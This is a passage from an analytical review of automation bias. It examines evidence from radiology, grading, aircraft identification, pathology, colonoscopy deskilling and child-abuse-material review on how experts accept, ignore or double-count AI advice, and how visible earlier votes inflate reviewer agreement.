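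A reader who moves from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" has still given the right answer, so the ratings overstate the number of errors. But the residents' doubts also led them to recommend more follow-up MRIs for the false alarms, 21 times out of 30 with the software compared with 9 without it. The specialists recommended one 6 times with the software and 8 times without it.

The software also raised the same residents' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this change was not statistically significant. An organisation that counted only the aneurysms found would conclude that the residents had caught up with the specialists.

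Each group had only three readers, so one unusual resident could have changed the results considerably. The specialists may also resist wrong verdicts less in a real clinic. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers in their study assumed that the maker had tuned it to catch nearly everything and showed little concern about misses. Although harmless when the software raises a false alarm, that assumption would be dangerous when it misses an aneurysm.

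### Teachers and a visibly wrong grade

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may not know the right answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) avoided this problem in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving reviewers almost everything they needed to work out the right answer. They recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10.

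The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and told the others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
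|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposed grade 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Teachers therefore corrected unfairly low grades less fully when they thought an AI had given them, but the effect is small on a ten-point scale.

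The label made no clear difference for lenient grades. The margin of error ran from 0.64 points smaller to 0.41 points larger with the AI label, a range that includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

The proposed grade itself may have a much larger effect than the AI label. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away from the fair grade. Teachers who thought the harsh grade came from a colleague still left almost half of this error in place. However, no group graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so some of the remaining error may reflect how strictly teachers would have graded anyway.

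In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper makes a weaker claim, because the margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, including age. Age and years of teaching also usually go together, so it would be odd for age to matter a great deal and experience hardly at all.

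Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent the teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is shaky because the teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a human's, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the AI label raised perceived ability.

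### Cadets and members of the public

Professional training might offer more protection than years in a job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and, like the cadets, had attended university.

Participants saw aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, participants could see all the features needed to identify the aircraft, so they could check the advice.

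When the AI's advice was wrong in these easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets made such switches 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the source was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public's two rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Giving more weight to a better-tested source is roughly what a sensible reviewer should do when the advice itself is hard to judge, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was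 right.

It is less clear that military or AI training made the difference. The cadets averaged 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Participants' AI background did not predict their errors, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

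The two surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI and seen it make mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. But the 45% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the number of rounds implies that it includes many in which participants kept their first answer because it already matched the advice. The figure therefore doesn't show that the two groups were equally likely to rely too little on the AI.

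Most importantly, the cadets were students, so the comparison may be some evidence about selection and training, but it doesn't show whether officers with 20 years' service would do better.

### Do experiments exaggerate the bias?

Many experiments on automation bias give people a task they have no reason to care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and help people interpret data. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the nine, five used paid online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks that did not match their work.

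All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts on a realistic task. Three studies that found it did too, but their evidence was much weaker than that of the other studies that found it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in those other studies accepted the AI's advice because they had no incentive to check it.

This is a serious objection to figures from online workers, but a count of studies can't show how much smaller the bias is among experts. A small study may find no bias because it has too few participants. The tally is also approximate, since the categories add up to ten studies although the survey counts nine.

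The objection applies less well to the mammography experiments. The radiologists in Cologne and the NHS readers were qualified and doing something close to their normal work, and wrong advice still affected them, though no patient's health depended on their answers. In Allegheny County, where the families were real, call screeners often resisted faulty risk scores, but they could also look up the correct records.

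Experiments also contain far more machine errors than ordinary work does. In the Cologne experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Sánchez therefore treats the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and Taib and colleagues as early signals rather than estimates of what happens in routine screening. In the MASAI trial, which was much larger and involved real patients, AI-supported reading did not raise the overall rate of interval cancers.

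A high rate of wrong suggestions exaggerates the total harm. By rough estimates, the very experienced Cologne radiologists would about break even if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and would gain about 8 points overall if only 5% were. At the lower rate, most patients would be better off, even though the radiologists would still accept many of the wrong suggestions.

But reviewers may be no less likely to accept a wrong verdict in ordinary work. People have more reason to become suspicious when they see a machine error every few minutes than when they see one a month. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that participants made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

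Whether an experiment overstates or understates how often reviewers are misled probably depends on the type of error. When problems are rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the software is fairly good. Kim and colleagues consider software that catches 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, it will raise about nine false alarms for every aneurysm it finds. In their experiment, only half of the scans contained a false alarm, and the practice cases contained none. Residents in a real clinic would see many more false alarms and might learn to doubt the software's flags, so the experiment may overstate how often they would be misled.

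For missed cancers, the NHS experiment may instead understate how often readers accept a wrong result. Of the 20 mammograms the software marked negative, 14 contained cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so a negative result is almost always right. Readers there have much more reason to trust a negative result, and may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### What experience protects against

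The strongest evidence that experience helps concerns false alarms. In the Munich study, false marks strongly affected the residents' ratings but not the neuroradiologists'. In the Cologne study, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than moderately or very experienced ones to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category. They averaged 4.0 on a score for this kind of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

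A reviewer can only dismiss a false alarm by recognising what caused it. Half of the false alarms in the Munich experiment were loops in a blood vessel, and others were small funnel-shaped widenings where an artery branches off. A neuroradiologist has seen many of these, but a resident who hasn't may reasonably ask for another scan, especially when the software seems more reliable than their own judgement. The inexperienced radiologists in Cologne gave the AI's accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at rating mammograms a median of 2.

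Years of service alone may not protect reviewers. The Munich specialists had more training in the relevant type of image as well as more years in the job, and the Greek teachers' years in the classroom made no clear difference to how they treated an AI's grade. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues relied less on the machine as their experience grew, but that helps only if they can also tell when it is wrong.

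Experience seems to protect much less against errors of omission. The NHS readers had a median of 14 years in the job, and their sensitivity still fell by 32 points on the cancers that the software missed. That is close to the 38-point rise in missed events among the undergraduates in Skitka's flight simulator, though the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

Newcomers might have done even worse. The NHS experiment had no inexperienced readers, and the Munich experiment had no missed aneurysms. To measure how much experience protects reviewers, researchers would have to give newcomers and veterans the same problems that the software had missed, with half of each group starting unaided and half starting with the software.

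## Why do reviewers stop checking, and does long use make it worse?

The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions had the images in front of them and the training to read them. Some may have skipped the check to save time or effort. Others may have examined the image but let the suggestion influence their judgement, or concentrated on whatever the software had marked. Long use could make this worse if reviewers who rarely work without the software lose the ability to spot a mistake.

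### Saving effort

Checking takes effort on every item but helps only when the machine is wrong. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of wrong verdicts. If the machine is wrong on one item in ten, a reviewer spends about 12 minutes on checks per mistake caught. If it is wrong on one in a hundred, that rises to about two hours. A better machine therefore makes it more tempting to stop checking, although each mistake does as much harm as before.

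In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra work discourages people from correcting a machine. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports and say whether each figure was correct. An AI had supposedly taken the figures from the tables, but the researchers had chosen them. A random half of the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one.

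The results cover the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong. Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to, but they rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. After adjustment for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

The extra work did not simply make people careless, but seems to have made them want stronger evidence before rejecting a figure, much like a reviewer who reaches the bottom of a ranked queue. Accuracy rose by two points despite the extra missed errors, so the share of correct figures that people wrongly rejected must have fallen by roughly five points or more. That is a good trade if both mistakes do equal harm, but a bad one if a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

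Lack of effort also can't explain most of the errors that got through. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typing mistake and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those where they needed to understand the accounting rules to see the problem. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Many had probably checked the figure but did not know the rules well enough to see what was wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was small or because participants lacked the knowledge to do better.

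Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The link remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But this is a correlation, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how well they read a table.

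The experiment also tested whether first impressions matter. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the other seven. However, trust may take longer to build, and ten tables would hardly be enough to test whether people learn to be careless with automated systems. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026), a commentary on using AI to extract data from research papers, cites work suggesting that they can.

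Macnamara also cites research in which people who felt more responsible for the outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people defer mainly to avoid the effort of checking. Someone who worries about making a mistake may see the machine as the safer choice.

### Time pressure and anchoring

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers have too little time. Twenty-eight pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without AI and then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

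Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong after a wrong AI estimate, and 29 changed from wrong to right after a correct one. Time pressure did not affect how often people were misled, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The misled estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance.

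The 7% is a rough measure of automation bias. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so a wrong AI estimate misled people more than 7% of the time. But nobody repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who estimates 26% one week might well estimate 23% two weeks later without advice, so some of the 38 changes would probably have happened anyway.

Time pressure had a clearer effect on how much weight pathologists gave the AI. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's earlier estimate and the AI's. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the final estimate was 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. The weight on the pathologist's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 without the countdown to 0.50 with it.

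The researchers interpret this pull as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown, but moving towards a second opinion is often sensible. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best combination is a simple average, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The pathologists' weighting was close to that, and their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. People who are less accurate in a hurry have good reason to rely more on advice.

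The pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less than when it was good, which is evidence of bias. They felt more confident with the AI than without it, but their confidence did little to protect them from this bias, because they relied on the AI more for the estimates they were most confident about. The AI may have caused some of this confidence, since giving an answer close to a second opinion is reassuring.

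### Where radiologists look

An AI tool can also change what reviewers pay attention to. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, they also saw scores from 1 to 100 for how suspicious particular regions were.

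| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Share of the breast viewed directly | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

With the software, the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, although they looked directly at about a seventh less of the breast. They spent that time on the suspicious area instead. They did not reach it any sooner, so the software probably helped them more with judging suspicious areas than with finding them.

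The same shift of attention could do harm when the software misses a cancer, because the radiologist then spends less time on the part of the breast that contains it. Gommers and colleagues report averages across all the cancers, so good results on the ones the software marked could hide worse results on the ones it didn't mark. When Taib and colleagues deliberately included cancers that the software had missed, readers searched slightly less and found far fewer of those cancers.

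### Two opinions from one image

Reviewers can also give a machine too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. The 2024 study of 140 radiologists, which found that experience did not predict who gained from AI, reanalysed data from this experiment, so the two are not separate evidence.

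The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better to copy it. When they saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average became no more accurate. Under-reliance seems to be only part of the problem, because on some X-rays the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule, the correct method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule uses odds, so a probability of 40% becomes odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67:

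new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in people with the disease than in people without it. If other evidence is already known, the ratio must compare only people who share that evidence. This matters when a radiologist and an AI have both assessed the same X-ray.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 60 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so a patient with a shadow has a 40% chance of being ill (60 out of 150). The AI also flags 60 ill patients and 90 healthy ones.

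If the AI's flags had nothing to do with the shadow, it would flag 36 of the 60 ill patients with a shadow (60%) and 9 of the 90 healthy ones (10%). A flag would then raise the probability of illness from 40% to 80%. But the shadow that worries the radiologist will probably trigger the AI too. Suppose it flags 54 of the ill patients with a shadow and 60 of the healthy ones. A flag then raises the probability only to 47% (54 out of 114), and a radiologist who arrives at 80% has counted the shadow twice.

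Double counting can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that the AI's flags are either strong or weak, and that they fall as follows:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 |
| Strong flag, all patients | 40 | 20 |
| Weak flag, all patients | 20 | 70 |
| Shadow and strong flag | 40 | 20 |
| Shadow and weak flag | 14 | 40 |
| Shadow and no flag | 6 | 30 |

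Across all patients, a weak flag raises the probability of illness from 10% to 22%. But for a patient with a shadow, it should lower the probability from 40% to 26%, because the AI gives most ill patients who have a shadow a strong flag. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent of the shadow would instead raise the probability to 63%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how real radiologists combine the two opinions with this equation:

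log(new odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they have already seen. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, as if it came from a different image.

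The last column below shows the results of applying these estimates to the pneumonia example. In every row, the radiologist has seen a shadow and starts from 40%.

| AI's output | Correct probability | Double counting, full weight | Double counting, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 67% | 92% | 60% |
| Weak flag | 26% | 63% | 47% |
| No flag | 17% | 23% | 36% |

After a strong flag or no flag, this radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, which is under-reliance. After a weak flag, the radiologist becomes more worried when they should become less worried. Trusting the AI more would make that mistake worse.

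The experiment produced a similar pattern. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a problem near zero, and hurt when they put it in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain without them, but hurt those who were confident, and usually correct, that nothing was wrong.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for under-reliance. The estimate of 0.26 assumes that the radiologists' stated probabilities are accurate, but some people say "80%" when they are right only half the time. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this, the weights were almost equal: 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The version with double counting still fitted best.

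Laziness is an unlikely cause here too. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve their performance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the two opinions properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its predictions.

### How both faults can occur in the same group

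The average result in this experiment was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings into three groups by how double counting should affect them.

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
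| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by group size, the changes add up to about 0.2 points, which is almost nothing. But in the two groups that make up three quarters of the readings, the radiologists ended up further from the specialists' verdict, on average. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss this and conclude that its radiologists were ignoring the AI.

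The two faults can also occur in different people, since an average can hide the fact that some ignore the software and others copy it. The radiologists in the experiment differed in how much weight they gave the AI, and 48% of them improved with it.

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment showed a similar mixture. They followed the AI across the 25% line in only 67 of 560 cases, which suggests some reluctance to defer to it. But in those 67 cases, they were wrong more often than right.

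### Do experienced reviewers lose their skill?

People who rely on a machine for long enough may become worse at the task itself, which Macnamara warns would also make them worse at noticing the machine's errors. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where four endoscopy centres introduced AI software for finding polyps in late 2021. The software then switched on and off automatically, running on some days but not others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

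*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

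No comparable group of endoscopists worked without AI throughout, so other changes may explain some or all of the fall. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should increase it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was not recorded in more than a third of cases, so the later patients may have been healthier in ways the researchers could not see. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advising caution about blaming AI alone.

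The endoscopists also seem to have become much busier. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. Doctors with more patients to see may search less thoroughly, whether or not they have used AI.

If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when there were none. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since it would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. A habit might also be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, so the endoscopists may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare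 to be sure of this.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline. Its six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, and a fall of roughly 2 to 5 points would be compatible with both studies.

The studies also measured different things. If the Polish endoscopists mainly overlooked very small adenomas, the Norwegian measure would have missed the same change because it excludes polyps under 5 mm. The Norwegian doctors also knew they were in a trial, and may have been more careful once the software was gone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal". The evidence that AI erodes the skill of experienced endoscopists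 is weak, but nobody has ruled out a modest loss, and none of these results covers the many years a doctor might use the software.

### Learning with the machine from the start

A beginner who always works with AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced reviewer could lose. The software could help beginners learn by pointing out things they would have overlooked, but it could also leave them with less practice at searching and deciding for themselves.

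There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later work of six endoscopists and report better quality measures for those who had trained with AI than for those who had not. With only six people, it is hard to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent. The Norwegian endoscopists' detection rates differed widely even before any of them used AI in the trial.

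Pedersen and colleagues expected their inexperienced endoscopists to keep their improvement after the software was removed, but the improvement did not last. However, the endoscopists were not complete beginners, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to tell whether they had learned anything.

Neither study tested whether people who learn with AI can catch its mistakes. They may struggle to, because recognising a false alarm, as the neuroradiologists did on brain scans, often takes knowledge that comes from practice, and beginners who always have AI help may get less practice.

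An organisation could easily overlook the problem. In the deference example, copying the machine hid most of the gap in skill between the novice and the expert. It would also hide most of any gap between people who learned the job with the machine and people who learned it without. The full gap would appear only if someone had to judge a case without the machine, for instance because it had broken down.

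The change would also be slow. If 5% of the staff leave each year at random and are replaced by beginners who have always used the machine, then after ten years about 40% of the staff will have learned the job that way, and after twenty years 64%. The remaining veterans could keep catching the machine's mistakes for much of that time, so the organisation might not notice the shortage until it had few people left who could train the others.

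## What is known about reviewers of online abuse material?

People who review images of child sexual abuse have more reason than most to want help from software. Trusting it saves them time, as it does for a radiologist or teacher, and also spares them from seeing distressing images. But if they miss an abusive image, a child may stay in danger, and if they wrongly label a harmless one, many websites may block it at once.

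### Hotlines, police and platforms

Hotline analysts assess web pages and images that they find themselves or that the public or police report. If the material is illegal, they ask the company hosting it to remove it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, has 17 analysts who assess reports and 11 assessors who grade individual images and videos. In 2024, according to its *Hotline assessment overview*, the IWF assessed 424,047 reports, of which 69% contained abuse imagery, and graded about 1.26 million images and videos. If the 11 assessors graded all of those images and videos, each averaged about 500 per working day.

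Police analysts examine files from suspects' phones and computers. Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) describe the British procedure in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*. Software compares the files with a national database of known images, and analysts look at the files that don't match. They decide whether each image shows a child and whether it is illegal, and assign it to one of three categories of severity.

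Platform moderators, who may be employees, contractors or volunteers, review posts that users or software have flagged. Some of them see abuse material, but most of their work concerns other content, such as insults and spam.

The oldest use of software in this work is matching known files by their hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. One type of hash finds only exact copies, while another encodes what the picture looks like and can match edited versions. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) explain in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* that companies scan for known hashes and remove matches without further verification. The verdict of the few people who reviewed the original file therefore applies wherever a copy appears.

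A classifier can estimate how likely a new file is to be illegal. IWF's *Classifiers*, from its 2020 annual report, describes planned software that would show analysts which reports most probably contained abuse material, so they could start with those involving the youngest children. Analysts would still make the assessments.

Other tools sort reports for the police. American companies report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received more than 18 million reports in 2018 and 21.7 million in 2020, according to INHOPE's *What is AviaTor*. AviaTor, an EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2024, built a database that removes duplicate reports and ranks the rest using hashes, image analysis and online research. AviaTor's users include 19 national police agencies, according to World Childhood Foundation's *AviaTor Project*.

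Ranking can only use the information in a report. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes two tips, each about one person uploading one file. One leads nowhere and the other uncovers ongoing abuse, but an officer could not have known from the reports which to investigate first.

### Have these tools made staff more consistent?

There is no good evidence that AI tools have evened out quality between reviewers of online abuse material. The IWF has a five-person quality team, under a different director from the rest of the hotline, that checks assessments for accuracy and consistency. But the IWF's overview gives no rate of agreement between assessors, with or without a classifier. DFKI's *Augmented Visual Intelligence and Targeted Online Research 2* describes AviaTor's goal as finding the most urgent cases faster. Its adoption by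 19 agencies suggests that police find it useful, but officers could still disagree about the tips it ranks.

In an Australian project, Mount, Mazerolle and colleagues (2021, *Triaging online child abuse material*) examined a risk assessment for sorting tips and found it unfit for the purpose. Only six of its questions were significantly linked to whether the police took action, a figure that does not show whether reviewers were consistent. The replacement covers factors such as immediate danger to a child and the chance of solving the case, and leaves some room for professional judgement. Mount and colleagues call it a decision support tool and do not present it as machine learning.

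On a sample of tips from 2018, the new tool's risk ratings matched the old tool's 93.6% of the time. Agreement between two tools doesn't show whether two officers would rate a tip alike. It is also weak evidence that the new tool is good, since the old tool was unfit. Using police action as the outcome is debatable too, because officers' past decisions about which tips to pursue may have been inconsistent.

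*Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill 2025) reviewed 33 studies from January 2010 to March 2024. Most measured how accurately software detected illegal files or suspicious conversations, and only seven tested a tool in realistic conditions. The review describes no study that compared how consistently staff worked with and without a tool.

The rapid review also describes no direct test of whether ranking narrows the gap between junior and senior analysts. Because the review was rapid, it may have missed one, but for now there is no direct support for the claim that ranking helps juniors catch up in this work. The claim would be hard to test because access to the images is tightly restricted.

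### How often experts agree without a machine

Software can do little to standardise experts' judgements if they already agree on almost all of them. Kloess and colleagues asked five analysts from one British police force to classify 100 files individually. The analysts agreed very closely on the category of severity (Fleiss' kappa 0.91), but much less on children's ages. The highest and lowest age estimates for an image were four to five years apart on average, though analysts normally only have to decide whether someone is under 18.

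The head of the unit chose the files from closed cases that ended in convictions, and the analysts placed nearly all of them in one of the three illegal categories. The study therefore tested how well the analysts agreed on the severity of illegal images, but hardly tested how well they agreed on whether an image was illegal, which they said was often harder to judge.

In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), five police employees who did not do this work every day judged whether images showed a child and were indecent. Each pair had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them. That leaves some disagreement for software to reduce, mostly about borderline images.

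Neither study compared beginners with experienced reviewers, and the 2021 paper recommends that future research take experience and training into account. Experience may not help with every part of the task. The same paper cites a test in which doctors were no better than lay people at judging whether physically mature young women in photographs were adults.

### What happens when reviewers can see earlier votes

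Rottier and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including the Dutch National Police, Interpol, the IWF and other hotlines. Many in the field regard triple verification, in which three reviewers must agree before a file enters a hash database, as the gold standard. Of the five organisations that Rottier and colleagues describe in detail, only two require it for every file. Another moved from three reviewers to two because its own evaluation found that the third added little, one varies the number with the difficulty of the case, and one leaves the procedure to its members. Organisations also differ in whether they show reviewers earlier votes.

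Seven interviewees thought two reviewers were necessary, and seven thought three were. Five interviewees thought AI could support the first or second review, but six wanted it used only to prioritise cases.

Rottier and colleagues then ran an experiment with the Dutch police. One police expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos as child abuse material, animal pornography or "other". Two more experts, who do this work daily, classified them again over two weeks in May 2025. They classified the first 1,000 items without seeing the earlier votes, but could open a tab that showed those votes for the other 1,031.

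| | Blind | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Cohen's kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Cohen's kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

When the experts could see their colleagues' votes, disagreement fell by almost three quarters. Nearly all of the drop was in still images, where they had disagreed most when they couldn't see the votes. This fits what one of them said afterwards about looking at colleagues' answers in doubtful cases.

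The comparison is imperfect because the two phases used different files, and the second set may have been easier. The blind phase also always came first. The results count near-identical copies as separate files, and the second phase had more of them. Still, these differences would have to be large to explain the whole change.

These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the experts became more accurate. The study counted a verdict as correct when all three votes matched, even if the second and third reviewers had copied a wrong first vote.

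A simple example shows how little the agreement rate reveals. Suppose that two reviewers judge whether each of 1,000 files is illegal, and that each makes 56 mistakes when working blind. If their mistakes are independent, they make the same mistake on about 3 files and disagree on 106, so they agree on 89.4%. Now let the second reviewer see the first one's votes, and let agreement rise to 97.1%. The number of mistakes could go up or down:

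| Per 1,000 files | Blind | Visible, best case | Visible, uniform copying | Visible, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Second reviewer's mistakes | 56 | 27 | 56 | 85 |
| First reviewer's mistakes that the second catches | 53 | 29 | 15 | 0 |

In the best case, the second reviewer uses the first one's votes to correct 53 mistakes of their own. But that alone can't raise agreement to 97.1%, because the first reviewer's votes can no longer change. The second reviewer must also adopt at least 24 of the first one's mistakes. So a second reviewer who becomes much more accurate may still catch fewer of the first one's mistakes.

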